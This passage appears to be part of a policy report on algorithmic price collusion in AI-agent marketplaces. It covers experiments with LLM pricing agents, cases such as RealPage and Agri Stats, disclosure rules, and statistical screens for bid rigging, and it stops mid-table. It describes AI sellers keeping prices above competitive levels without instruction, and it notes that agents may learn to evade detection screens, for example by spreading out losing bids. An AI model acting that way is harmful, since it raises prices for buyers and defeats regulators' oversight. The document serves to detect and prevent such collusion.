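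Suppose the model starts with no preference, so $\theta$ is 0.5, and let $c$ be the probability that both sellers receive the same advice. A seller told to charge the high price then earns $3c + 1.5(1-c)$ on average, and one told to charge the low price earns $2c + 3.5(1-c)$. The high price does better if $c$ is more than two thirds. The sellers receive the same advice either when both answers match the leaning or when neither does, so

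$$c = \rho^2 + (1-\rho)^2$$

and $c$ passes two thirds when $\rho$ passes about 0.789. In general, if $r$ is half of what each seller earns when both charge the high price, and the low-price profit stays at 2, the critical level is

$$\rho_c = \frac{1+\sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2}$$

Below this level, retraining always drives the model towards low prices. Above it, the market can settle in either of two states, depending on where the model starts. With $\rho$ at 0.85, a model that initially favours high prices in fewer than about 15% of rounds becomes competitive. Otherwise it ends up favouring them in about 85% of rounds, at least if it retrains on plenty of data. Each seller then charges the high price about 74% of the time, which gives a collusion index of 0.74. The occasional low prices make the pattern harder for a regulator to spot.

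Retraining on small batches makes the outcome partly random, which in this example helped buyers. When the model started with no preference, 15% of simulated markets ended in collusion if it retrained after every round, compared with 100% if it retrained after every 64 rounds. Cao and Hu therefore worry that the long gaps between major model releases increase the risk of collusion.

Neither seller in this model sees the other's price, so no disclosure rule could prevent the outcome. The sellers also don't punish each other, and high prices persist only because both keep following advice that each could profitably ignore. A seller that checked the advice against its own sales would soon discover this, so the model makes a strong assumption that sellers always follow the advice. The model also requires the provider to learn from both sellers' results. Sellers can prevent this by refusing to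 let the provider train on their data, but any tendency toward high prices from the original training would remain.

The revised version of the paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026), adds that using different AI providers pushes the market towards competition, because sellers' prices then depend less on one model's leaning. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion using a different market model, in which consumers are worse off when algorithms are more closely correlated.

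### Mixing models from different companies

Lee tested whether model diversity helps in practice. Four sellers competed in a larger version of the same pricing market, where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The sellers ran on the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Lee tested markets with four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, and one copy of all four, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds per run. The agents saw one another's past prices but could not communicate.

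The table gives the average collusion index. Two of the four sellers used the row's model and the other two used the column's, so all four used the same model where the row and column match.

| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Claude | | 0.79 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek | | | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| GPT | | | | −0.15 |

Mixed markets as a group were not reliably less collusive than single-model markets. Gemini and Claude together came closer to monopoly profits than either did alone. However, with one copy of each model, the index averaged only 0.02, and half of those runs ended near the competitive price. Lee found only this mixture to be significantly less collusive than its component models after correcting for multiple comparisons, and only on one of two tests.

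In 14 of the 20 runs with four GPT sellers, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left and profits collapsed, so GPT's negative numbers don't mean that it competed. A cartel charging the monopoly price would have been better for buyers. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices got stuck at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, while the agents described a stable cooperative arrangement in their notes.

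Opening prices explain much of the pattern. In every run, every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, even though the models' usual randomness was on. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped falling after that. Because Gemini started highest, markets containing it tended to settle at higher prices.

Coordination in these markets didn't depend on harsh punishment. After round 30, when a rival undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their own prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers profited from this by charging a few cents less than the others. The model that did most to raise prices was not the one that gained most, so an operator that penalises only the price leader would miss the sellers that benefit from following it.

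A single seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the other three kept theirs unchanged would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. The agents rarely tried a cut that large. A more capable model might do so and break up the arrangement, or it might foresee a possible price war and decide against it. Lee used cheap models with little reasoning, so the results don't show which would happen.

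### Learners that ignore their rivals

Sellers can reach high prices even when their software ignores competitors. Cao and Hu cite a 2015 study by Cooper and colleagues in which sellers used demand models that left out competition. Depending on the details, prices ended up anywhere from competitive to collusive.

A small example shows how this can happen. Two sellers have no costs, and each sells

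$$q = 10 - 2p + p_{\text{rival}}$$

Both sellers charge 3.33 if they compete and 5 if they act as a monopolist. Suppose each seller ignores its rival and moves its own price up and down a little to see how its sales respond.

If the two experiment at unrelated times, each finds that raising its price by 1 costs it 2 sales. But if they happen to move their prices together, the rival's increase sends back one of the lost customers, and each seller sees its sales fall by only 1. Both conclude that their customers hardly care about price. If $k$ is the correlation between their experiments, and the experiments are equally large, both sellers end up charging

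$$p = \frac{10}{3-k}$$

which is the competitive price when $k$ is 0 and the monopoly price when $k$ is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, they charge 4, and the collusion index is already 0.64. Neither has seen the other's price or intended anything beyond measuring its own demand. Hansen, Misra and Pai found in 2021 that learning algorithms could produce this kind of correlation by themselves.

Copies of one model seem especially likely to run the same experiments, given that Lee's Gemini sellers all opened at the same price to the cent. An operator could make the experiments less alike by applying price changes after random delays, but hiding rivals' prices would not help. The operator could also correct the sellers' mistake by telling each one how much it would have sold at a slightly lower price if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. Like telling bidders the minimum bid to win, this could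 reveal a rival's price when there are only two sellers.

### The objection that the markets are artificial

Several economists doubt that results like these apply to real markets. Den Boer and colleagues argued in 2022 that Q-learning programs collude only after far more rounds than any firm would wait for, and only if the firms have all chosen a suitable algorithm. Li and Mehrotra showed in 2025 that sellers reach competitive prices when each learns independently from its own data, without information about competitors. In the example above, this is the case where the experiments are unrelated.

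Language models weaken the first part of that objection, because the GPT-4 agents reached high prices within about 100 rounds. Firms also don't have to coordinate on an algorithm if most of them already buy from the same few companies.

The results for language models are disputed, however. The consultancy Keystone ran longer two-seller simulations with GPT-4o and o3-mini and found that prices settled at the competitive level. It attributed the difference from the experiment by Fish and co-authors to newer models and more rounds. Newer models alone can't explain it, since Fish and co-authors later got high prices from GPT-5.2 too. They also got high prices when they added noise or paired different kinds of pricing agent. Lee's results ranged from near-monopoly profits to none, which suggests that the choice of model could account for much of the disagreement.

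A bigger weakness is that nearly all of these pricing experiments model customers as a formula that never haggles, waits or looks for a new supplier. When Agrawal and colleagues used language models as buyers and kept the sellers from talking to each other, trades took place slightly below the competitive price. The evidence for silent collusion therefore applies more to posted-price shops than to markets where buyers' agents bargain.

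There is little field evidence yet on language models in particular. Fish and co-authors cite a study by Adams and colleagues in which firms that adopted AI pricing saw their markups grow faster, but those firms may have differed from others before they adopted it. For now, the experiments are good evidence that some current models will keep prices high in simple markets without being told to, but weak evidence of how much a real marketplace would lose.

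### Counting and capping models

An operator worried about shared models could ask every seller which model it uses, but publishing the answers would be a mistake. A seller that knows its rivals run the same model can use its own copy to predict their prices and to test price increases privately before trying them. Even publishing a total may reveal too much. If nine of the ten sellers use one model, each of the nine could work out that eight of its nine rivals use the same model it does. The operator and the regulator can use the answers without sharing them with sellers, who might then have to guess their rivals' models from writing style.

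A cap on the number of sellers using one model is harder to justify. With four sellers, a limit of two per model would have permitted Lee's most collusive market, which had two Gemini and two Claude sellers. The market with four different models had the lowest index of the seven combinations with fewer than two GPT sellers, but a limit of one seller per model would be impractical with 50 sellers and a handful of good models.

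Caps would also be hard to enforce. The operator sees a seller's offers but not the software behind them, and two products with different names may use the same underlying model. Cao and Hu point out that companies often train smaller models to imitate a leading one, which can pass on its pricing behavior. A cap would also disadvantage sellers that arrived too late to use the best model. In Project Deal, people represented by weaker models got worse prices.

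Testing the actual mixture of models is more promising than counting them. Before admitting a new agent, the operator could run it in a simulated market alongside the models that current sellers use, vary the instructions, and check whether prices settle above the competitive level. The operator would have to repeat the test whenever a widely used model changed, since the ranking of models will go out of date within months, by Lee's estimate. If a combination leads to high prices, the operator can recruit more sellers or watch prices more closely in that part of the market, without telling anyone which model to use.

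## Shared pricing software and the law on exchanging information

Sellers that use the same language model may price alike without exchanging any data, but those that use the same pricing service may also be sharing data through it. The company that runs the service sees every client's prices, sales and costs, and chooses what each client learns. A marketplace operator that offers its sellers a pricing tool or a ready-made sales agent is in the same position. In theory, such an intermediary can help a cartel more by hiding some of what it knows than by sharing everything.

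### What a colluding intermediary would hide

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, model sellers of identical goods that see one another's prices but don't know how strong demand is. An intermediary does know, and it decides what to tell all of them in order to maximise their joint profit. The sellers can ignore the price it recommends, so each weighs the profit from undercutting now against its share of future collusive profits.

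Cartel members are most tempted to undercut when demand is strong, because the current round is then worth a lot compared with an average future one. Rotemberg and Saloner showed in 1986 that a cartel that can see demand may have to cut its prices in a boom to keep its members from undercutting. The intermediary can avoid that price cut by concealing how strong the boom is. Its best policy, called "upper censorship", is to reveal the exact level of demand when it is below some cutoff and recommend the monopoly price for that level. Above the cutoff, it reveals only that demand is high and recommends the best price for the average of the hidden levels.

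Suppose four sellers have no costs and put a weight of 0.8 on the next round. At a price of $p$, customers buy $s-p$ units, where $s$ is 60, 100 or 140 with equal probability. A monopolist that knew $s$ would charge half of it (30, 50 or 70) and earn 900, 2,500 or 4,900. Let $\Pi$ be the sellers' joint profit in a round and $V$ their average joint profit per round. A seller that undercuts takes all of $\Pi$ once and then loses its share of $V$ permanently, so the $n$ sellers can sustain collusion only if

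$$\Pi \le \frac{\delta V}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}$$

which equals $4V/3$ in this example.

If the intermediary reveals only whether demand is low, sellers that learn it isn't low expect an average $s$ of 120. They charge 60 and expect a joint profit of 3,600. Averaged over all rounds, $V$ is 2,700, so the limit is exactly 3,600 and collusion just holds. If the sellers knew the exact level of demand, they could not sustain a profit of 4,900 in the busiest rounds and would have to cut the price to about 23. The table compares these two policies with no disclosure. Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay.

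| What the sellers learn | Price at $s=60$ | Price at $s=100$ | Price at $s=140$ | Average joint profit | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,783 |
| Only whether demand is low | 30 | 60 | 60 | 2,700 | 1,483 |
| Exact demand | 30 | 50 | 23 | 2,040 | 2,836 |

At the middle level of demand, the sellers charge 60, which is more than a fully informed monopolist would. The intermediary accepts a slightly lower profit in those rounds because it needs them to hide which rounds have the highest demand.

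### When better forecasts hurt buyers

Software that has no information about demand can only produce the outcome in the first row of the table. If it learns to forecast demand and discloses information selectively, the sellers' profit rises by 8% and consumer surplus falls by 17%. Sellers with better information charge more when many customers want to buy and less when few do, so the price increases apply to more orders than the price cuts.

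Miklós-Thal and Tucker found in 2019 that better forecasts could benefit buyers by forcing a cartel to cut prices in booms. They assumed that the software passed on all its information, but an intermediary that serves the cartel would withhold the forecasts that lead to price cuts.

Sugaya and Wolitzky find that, with the same kind of demand curve, a more accurate intermediary makes consumers better off if the uncertainty is about the sellers' common cost instead. The intermediary then hides low costs, when undercutting is most profitable, much as the Kumatori ring did by collecting the plans for its largest job.

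The last row of the table suggests that an operator could help buyers by giving every seller the full demand forecast. For linear demand, the best policy for consumers is to announce only whether demand is above or below a cutoff, with high demand setting off a price war. I would be wary of relying on this, because it assumes that sellers find the most profitable arrangement available to them. In Ye's simulations, described earlier, a forecast that both sellers could see instead helped them avoid price wars.

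### Colluding on total sales

An intermediary may help sellers police a cartel without revealing anything about individual sellers. In *Information exchange in cartels*, Awaya and Krishna (2020) study Stigler's problem of secret price cuts. Each firm sees only its own sales, which vary so much by chance that it can't easily tell when a rival has undercut it. They identify conditions under which such firms can collude very little, and prove that the firms can earn close to monopoly profits if a third party publishes the industry's total sales.

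This works because totals are usually steadier than any one firm's sales. Suppose each of four sellers sells about 100 units a week, give or take 30, mostly because customers switch between sellers at random. The switching cancels out in the total, which stays within 10 or so of 400. One seller then secretly cuts its price and gains 60 sales, taking 10 from each rival and attracting 30 that nobody would otherwise have made. A rival won't notice the loss of 10 sales, but it will notice a total of 430. It can't tell who cheated, but all the sellers can respond with a price war, and that threat may deter cheating.

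Totals help sellers only if a price cut brings in new business. In a market where one buyer always orders the same amount, the total never changes, so sellers learn nothing from it. The sellers must also trust the figures. In the lysine cartel, a Swiss consulting firm called AC-Treuhand audited the members' sales.

Competition authorities have generally treated aggregated data as safer. Awaya and Krishna quote the European Commission's 2011 guidelines, which described aggregated data as "much less likely" to restrict competition than data about individual companies, and similar advice from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The main legal test was whether a participant could work out a rival's figures. Japan's authority refused to allow even totals in the titanium sponge industry, because it had only two firms and each could subtract its own sales to find the other's. Awaya and Krishna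 prove that data can pass this test and still help a cartel, because the cartel can detect cheating without identifying the cheat. The 2011 guidelines did mention this danger, but only as an exception for small, stable groups of firms.

This result can be consistent with the simulations in which averaged prices disrupted punishment, because the starting points differ. In those simulations, averages replaced rivals' exact current prices, while here totals were added to a market in which firms saw no information about one another. An operator that already publishes each seller's figures may therefore make collusion harder by publishing totals instead, but one that publishes nothing could make collusion easier by starting to publish totals.

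### The American safe harbour

For years, American guidance turned the idea that old, aggregated data is safe into numbers. Under policy statements that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in the 1990s, the agencies would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if it met these conditions:

- A third party ran the survey.
- The data was more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each statistic.
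- No provider accounted for more than 25% of a statistic.
- Nobody could identify a particular provider's prices or pay from the results.

The statements covered health care, but companies in other industries treated them as a general safe harbour. The Justice Department withdrew them in February 2023, saying they had become too permissive about sharing information, and the FTC followed in July. Companies could no longer rely on meeting the thresholds, but the withdrawal did not make every survey illegal. Courts still judge exchanges by their likely effects on competition.

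### RealPage and rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. It combined its clients' near-real-time data on rents and vacancies with information it gathered in more than 50,000 phone calls a month. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that landlords were using the software to share sensitive information and avoid competing. RealPage's lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the company's use of aggregated and anonymised data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

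The two sides settled without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different limits for each use of non-public data from competing landlords:

- **Recommending a rent:** RealPage may not use this data at all, even if it is old. A narrow exception covers buildings that have less than two years of data of their own. RealPage can fill the gap with figures from another metropolitan area.
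- **Training the models:** The data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from current leases. Models may not learn about differences between areas smaller than a state.
- **Showing data to landlords:** The software may not reveal competitors' data in any form, however old, aggregated or anonymous it is.

RealPage must also stop collecting non-public data through market surveys for use in its recommendations, and may not make its recommendations hard to reject. According to the government's complaint, property managers could accept recommendations in bulk but had to decline them one at a time. Limits on daily price changes must now apply equally to increases and decreases.

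A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). Landlords also faced claims for using the software, and one of them, LivCor, accepted a separate final judgment (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026).

Sugaya and Wolitzky also use RealPage to illustrate their theory. They cite research by Calder-Wang and Kim in which landlords using the software cut rents sharply during the financial crisis and charged modestly more than other landlords in other years. This fits a service that gives its clients precise bad news and vague good news. But Sugaya and Wolitzky have no direct evidence that RealPage withheld data to stop landlords undercutting one another. The explanation they quote came from a manager at one landlord, who told a property owner that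 RealPage anonymised the data because of "potential pricing collusion". Their model also assumes that every seller uses the intermediary, but RealPage's clients had about 10% of the US rental market, with a much higher share in some places.

### Agri Stats and meat prices

Agri Stats collected data directly from the accounting systems of competing chicken, pork and turkey companies, audited it and sold it back to them in detailed reports. The complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States of America et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), alleges that the audits stopped companies from hiding or withholding information from one another. An executive at the pork company Smithfield summarised the consulting advice that came with the reports as "Just raise your price." The complaint also alleges that Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to restaurants and grocery stores.

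The weekly sales reports showed each company how its price for a product compared with the national average and where it ranked among its competitors. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains how this could raise prices even without a cartel. A company that learned it was among the cheapest could raise its price with little fear of losing customers, because most of the alternatives cost more. Some product categories had only two participating companies, so averaging hid very little.

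The government's economist found that companies were nearly twice as likely to raise the price of a product the reports marked cheap as to lower the price of one marked expensive. When Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports, pork prices fell up to 14.7% and turkey prices up to 13.6%, after adjusting for other factors. Bacon prices rose more than 20% after a bacon report began and fell about 8.6% after it ended. No court tested these estimates at trial. The suspension also came in late 2019, shortly before the pandemic disrupted meat production, so its effect is harder to isolate.

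Under the settlement the government proposed in May 2026, Agri Stats may no longer produce sales reports. It can still report production and costs, mostly as industry averages, but it may not name the participants or tell a company its rank. It must also sell most of its reports to anyone who wants them, including meat buyers. The table compares the numerical limits with those of the old safe harbour and the RealPage judgment.

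| Rule | Age of data | Contributors to a statistic | Largest contributor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former safe harbour | More than 3 months | At least 5 | 25% |
| RealPage, data for training models | At least 12 months, and no current leases | Not relevant, since landlords see no statistics | Not relevant |
| Agri Stats, production and cost reports | At least 45 days on average, and 90 days after a production decision | At least 3, for statistics covering half or more of a segment's sales | 70% |

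The thresholds for Agri Stats are looser than those the agencies withdrew as too permissive, although the Agri Stats thresholds apply to production and costs rather than prices. If one company supplies 70% of the data behind an average, the average will mostly follow that company. The subsidiary Express Markets may continue to publish price reports that are more aggregated, which buyers can also purchase. Any new price category needs at least five contributors, none with more than 50% of sales.

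The Danish concrete case suggested that delays of this length do little on their own to weaken a cartel. An age limit makes the data less useful for predicting a rival's current prices, but how quickly the data loses that value depends on the market. The US Department of Justice points out that figures several months old may still be current where companies renew contracts only once or twice a year.

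An interim order has required Agri Stats to follow the proposed terms since 18 May 2026, while the court considers the settlement. In a separate case brought by consumers, a judge approved a settlement in September that involved no cash but required the company to change its behaviour (Vickers, 2026, *US judge approves Agri Stats settlement, finds value in behavioral changes*).

### California, New York and the European Union

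California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software in every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. The definition does not exempt public data. The law forbids using or distributing such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends, but sharing the software is not illegal in itself. The law also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York went further for rented homes in 2025, when it banned landlords from setting rents with software that recommends them using pooled data from several owners.

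Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, the assessment of an information exchange depends on how sensitive, recent and detailed the information is, whether it is genuinely public, and how the market works. The guidelines set no universal thresholds for the age of the information or the number of contributors. Exchanging plans for future prices is especially risky and can be illegal even without proof of any effect. The guidelines also cover exchanges between competitors through a third party, such as a platform operator or the provider of a shared pricing tool.

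A Lithuanian case shows how this can happen on a marketplace. The operator of Eturas, an online booking system for travel agencies, sent them a message about limiting discounts and then changed the software to cap automatic discounts at 3%. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled that national courts could presume that an agency took part in collusion if it knew of the message and did not object or otherwise distance itself, even if the agencies never wrote to one another. An agent marketplace could create the same problem by sending every seller's agent a recommended minimum price.

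### The French opinion on AI agents

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, considered agents specifically in its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). The opinion reports that several companies had warned the authority that algorithmic collusion could arise if agents began setting prices for online shops and negotiating them for buyers. Tacit coordination among sellers could follow if there were only a few different agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the worldwide market for AI agents in May 2026.

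The authority concluded that agents were still too limited for algorithmic cartels, because they could not yet negotiate or truly act for a buyer on their own. This reasonably describes French online shopping, where fully automated purchases were not yet available. But sellers can coordinate through pricing software even if every buyer is human, as the authority had warned in a 2019 study with its German counterpart. Agents have also negotiated purchases in trials, including Anthropic's Project Deal, which the opinion mentions. None of the opinion's six recommendations deals specifically with collusion.

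### An operator that supplies the agents

The American settlements bind only the companies involved, so a marketplace does not have to follow RealPage's twelve-month rule. The settlements are still the most detailed guide to what the US authorities will accept from a company that handles competitors' data. An operator that supplies pricing tools or sales agents to competing sellers would be wise to base each recommendation only on that seller's own records and on public information. It should also let sellers reject a recommendation as easily as they accept it, and not reward them for accepting.

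Language models make it harder to keep sellers' data separate, because information can pass from one seller to another without appearing in a report. If the operator trains one negotiating model on every seller's recent deals, a discount seller B gave last week could influence what seller A's agent offers today. A shared memory would pass the information on even faster. The operator could prevent this by giving each seller's agent a separate memory and by training only on public data or on deals old enough to reveal little about current prices.

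These limits also complicate the earlier suggestion that an operator could run counterfactual updating inside its own bidding tool. The tool would use rivals' non-public bids to choose each seller's next bid, which closely resembles what RealPage agreed to stop doing. The aim of making bidding more competitive might help the operator's defense, but the operator would need legal advice first.

None of these rules bans tacit collusion. The RealPage judgment allows the software to use advertised rents, as well as unadvertised ones that a landlord would tell anyone who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter. Companies in Europe may also adapt independently to what they see competitors doing. If the four sellers in the running example use separately built agents that read public prices and keep their own prices at 100, nobody has exchanged private data or coerced anyone, and a court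 would probably find no agreement. The same is true of sellers whose agents choose the same price because they run on the same language model.

Restricting only private exchanges may encourage companies to publish more data. The antitrust lawyer Lee Hepner told Agri-Pulse that the Agri Stats settlement gives meat companies an incentive to work around its restrictions by "sharing more data publicly". On an agent marketplace, sellers could do the same by putting their prices and stock levels in public listings, unless the operator's rules limit what a listing may contain.

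## What hiding information costs, and who should still see it

Rules that hide bids and prices from colluding sellers can also hide them from people who need them. Bidders who are unsure what a job will cost can learn from one another's bids. Buyers need prices to compare offers, potential new sellers need them to judge whether a market is worth entering, and investigators need bid data to detect cartels. An operator can avoid most of these problems by showing different information to different parties.

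### What bidders learn from one another

Every seller in the running example knows that an order costs 60 to fill. In many markets, sellers can only estimate their costs. Suppose four builders bid to repair a roof. The job would cost any of them 80, but their estimates are 60, 75, 85 and 100. If each bids its estimate in a sealed second-price auction, the builder with the lowest estimate wins, receives 75 and loses 5. The estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic bidder wins. Economists call this the winner's curse. Experienced builders protect themselves by bidding above their estimates.

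In an open auction, builders see when their rivals drop out and can infer what those rivals think the job will cost. Milgrom and Weber proved in 1982 that this should help the auctioneer. Under their linkage principle, giving bidders more information about what is being auctioned improves the average price for the auctioneer if the bidders' estimates are related and they aren't colluding.

An example with two builders shows why. The job costs either 60 or 100, with equal probability, and each builder privately inspects it and gets the right answer three times in four. Under second-price rules, a small change in a builder's bid affects the result only when its rival has bid about the same, which means that both inspections gave the same answer. Each builder should therefore bid the average cost of the job when both inspections give the answer it got. Two inspections that both indicate 60 are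 right 90% of the time, so a builder whose inspection indicates 60 bids 64, and one whose inspection indicates 100 bids 96.

The buyer pays 64 if both bid low, which happens five times in sixteen, and 96 otherwise. The average price is 86 and the average cost is 80. The builders' profit of 6 comes from cases where their inspections disagree and the optimistic builder wins at 96. If the buyer publishes a third inspection of the same quality, private information is worth less and the average price falls to about 85.4. A perfect report would lower it to 80.

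*Why are open ascending auctions popular?* (Offerman, Romagnoli and Ziegler, 2020) tested whether open bidding delivers this benefit. Groups of five people bid for an item that was worth the same to all of them, 100 points on average. Each person saw only a private estimate of its value, with a typical error of 35 points. A hundred people took part in each of three formats, all with second-price rules. In theory, letting bidders see when others dropped out should raise the average price from 95.8 to 97.4 points.

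| Format | What bidders saw of their rivals | Average price | Typical gap between price and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed clock | Nothing | 103.4 | 20 |
| Open clock | The price at which each one dropped out | 103.9 | 22 |
| Open outcry | Their bids, which could jump by any amount | 112.2 | 30 |

Seeing rivals drop out did not significantly change the price, but it made the price a worse guide to the item's value. A fixed price of 100 would have been about as accurate as the price from the clock auction where exits were visible. Some bidders with low estimates seem to have stayed in out of spite, which misled the others. The remaining bidders also gave too much weight to the latest exit and too little to their own estimates.

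The outcry auction raised more money because people made reckless jump bids and became attached to items they were temporarily winning. Winners lost money on average. Language models may not share these habits, and bidders who keep losing money will leave the marketplace.

The participants were mostly students, and Offerman and colleagues do not extend their findings to spectrum auctions, where game theorists advise the bidders. But they cite evidence that construction professionals suffer from the winner's curse just as students do. Sealing the bids in everyday auctions therefore probably loses little useful learning. Publishing the losing bids afterwards may even be harmful, since Dufwenberg and Gneezy found in 2002 that it reduced revenue in sealed first-price auctions for items of uncertain value.

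### Telling bidders about the item instead

An operator can give bidders better information without showing them one another's bids, for example by publishing an inspection report, a more precise specification or a machine's history. Offerman and his co-authors cite an earlier experiment in which high-quality reports from the auctioneer raised both revenue and efficiency, though by less than theory predicted.

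Operators may be tempted to withhold some of this information for their own benefit. *InfoBid* (Yin, 2025) simulated second-price auctions with ten GPT-4o agents as bidders. The setting resembled online advertising, where a platform often knows more than an advertiser about what a particular viewer is worth to that advertiser. Each agent's value was a random number between 0 and 1, and Yin varied what the agents learned about it. Some learned the exact number, while others learned only whether it was in the high or low group, sometimes with the group's average.

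Agents that knew their exact values bid them. Agents that knew only that they were in the high group tended to bid below their own estimates, and those in the low group tended to bid above theirs. Telling agents the group average reduced both errors.

The operator earned the most when it told a small group of top bidders only the average of their values. With ten bidders, the highest value is about 0.91 on average and the second-highest about 0.82, so under full disclosure the item sells for about 0.82. If the top two know only that their values average 0.86, and both bid that amount, the price rises to 0.86, but half the time the item goes to the bidder with the lower value.

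These experiments provide little evidence about collusion. Yin varied what agents knew about themselves, not about rivals' bids, and treated each auction separately. In their written explanations, the agents never mentioned what their rivals might do. The results do show that an operator can gain by withholding information even when this makes the market less efficient, so a claim that secrecy prevents collusion deserves some scrutiny.

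### How agent buyers compare offers

Buyers need to see offers, but seeing more of them doesn't guarantee a better choice. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, language models acting for customers searched for restaurants or contractors, asked them questions and placed orders. When the system supplied the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. With ordinary search in a market of 300 restaurants, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they saw.

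The models also rarely waited to compare proposals. Each chose the first one it received between 60% and 100% of the time, so businesses had more to gain from replying quickly than from offering a better deal.

This can keep prices high even without collusion. Suppose only one buyer in five compares offers in the four-seller market, and the others accept the first reply, which is equally likely to come from any seller. A seller that always charges 100 wins a quarter of the orders from buyers that don't compare, and makes an average profit of 8 per order placed in the market. Every seller can make at least that much by charging 100, so the average price cannot fall below 92.

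An operator can remove the race by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together. The order on the page may matter less, since the stronger models in Microsoft's study showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results. But *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) assumes that an agent gives position roughly eight to ten times as much weight as differences in price and quality, and *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites experiments in which product order, ratings and short persuasive messages shifted agents' choices substantially and predictably. Operators should probably randomize the order and test the agents that use their marketplace.

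Agents that compare offers can get low prices. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), model buyers hired experts whose work they could not fully judge, and usually gave most of their business to one expert. Prices were often between 2.7 and 4.7, compared with 5.2 to 5.8 in a similar experiment with people. But experts with purely selfish instructions still cheated their customers at very high rates, so these buyers needed better information about quality more than lower prices.

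Better-informed shoppers can also weaken price competition. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model a market with a high-quality, a middle-quality and a low-quality product. An AI assistant shows each customer the two products that suit them best. Some customers see the middle product beside the premium one and others see it beside the cheap one, but its seller can set only one price. A price cut would attract thrifty customers but earn the seller less on each sale to the rest. The seller may prefer to keep its price up, which lets the premium seller charge more too. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) cites similar theoretical work showing that easier search can help buyers but better-informed search can weaken competition.

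### What new sellers need to know

A company deciding whether to enter a market needs some idea of what orders sell for. Suppose a newcomer would spend 300 on setup and 70 to fill each order, and expects to win 20 of the next 100 orders. At a price of 90, it would make 400 before the setup cost, so it should enter. At 80, it would make only 200, so it should stay out. Hiding all past prices would therefore protect a cartel from the competitors its high prices would otherwise attract.

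The newcomer does not need to know who bid what. The operator could announce once a quarter that most orders sold for between 90 and 100, and roughly how many there were. A ring member that secretly took orders at 99 would leave the announced price range unchanged, so the ring would learn little from it. A long price war would still show up in the announcements. Past prices may make entry look more profitable than it is, because existing sellers can cut their prices when a newcomer arrives.

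### A statistical screen for bid rigging

Investigators need much more detail. A screen is a calculation that picks out bidding patterns that are unusual under competition. One common screen uses the tendency of a ring to keep its chosen winner clear of the other bids, while the losers bunch together at prices that are meant to lose. It divides the winner's lead by the spread of the losing bids:

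$$\text{relative distance}=\frac{\text{second-lowest bid}-\text{lowest bid}}{\text{standard deviation of the losing bids}}$$

In the earlier example, the competitive bids were 64, 70, 75 and 90. The winning bid was 6 below the next lowest, and the losing bids had a standard deviation of 10.4. Dividing the first number by the second gives a relative distance of about 0.6. A ring might instead bid 92, 98, 99 and 100. The gap is still 6, but the standard deviation is 1, so the relative distance is 6. For the Kumatori housing complex, Imakatsu bid 630 million yen and the other four bid between 705 and 723 million, so the relative distance was at least 7.

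The same screen could have missed most of Kumatori's rigged auctions, because on ordinary jobs the runner-up usually bid only slightly more than the winner. An investigator would have had to look for other signs, such as builders taking turns winning, which requires bidders' names and a long series of auctions. The screen would also miss sellers that all bid 100 and let the buyer choose. No version of the screen works if the operator keeps only the winning price.

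A suspicious result does not prove collusion. One seller may have much lower costs than the others, and sellers that use the same language model may make similar bids without colluding. Suppose sellers have rigged 50 of 1,000 markets, and a screen flags 80% of the rigged markets and 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 40 rigged markets and 95 honest ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged markets would be rigged. Screens are useful for deciding which markets to investigate further.

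Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, survey these methods along with other ways to fight cartels. They cite studies in which machine-learning screens developed in one country also worked in others, and in which screens caught rings that included only some of the bidders. They warn that AI agents may learn to avoid detection. A ring that knew the formula above could spread out its losing bids, so an operator should keep its exact tests secret and audit some markets at random.

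### Who sees what

These needs differ enough that an operator can meet most of them without showing sellers detailed information about one another. In a market like the one with four sellers, the operator could divide the information as follows.

| Party | What it sees | When |
|---|---|---|
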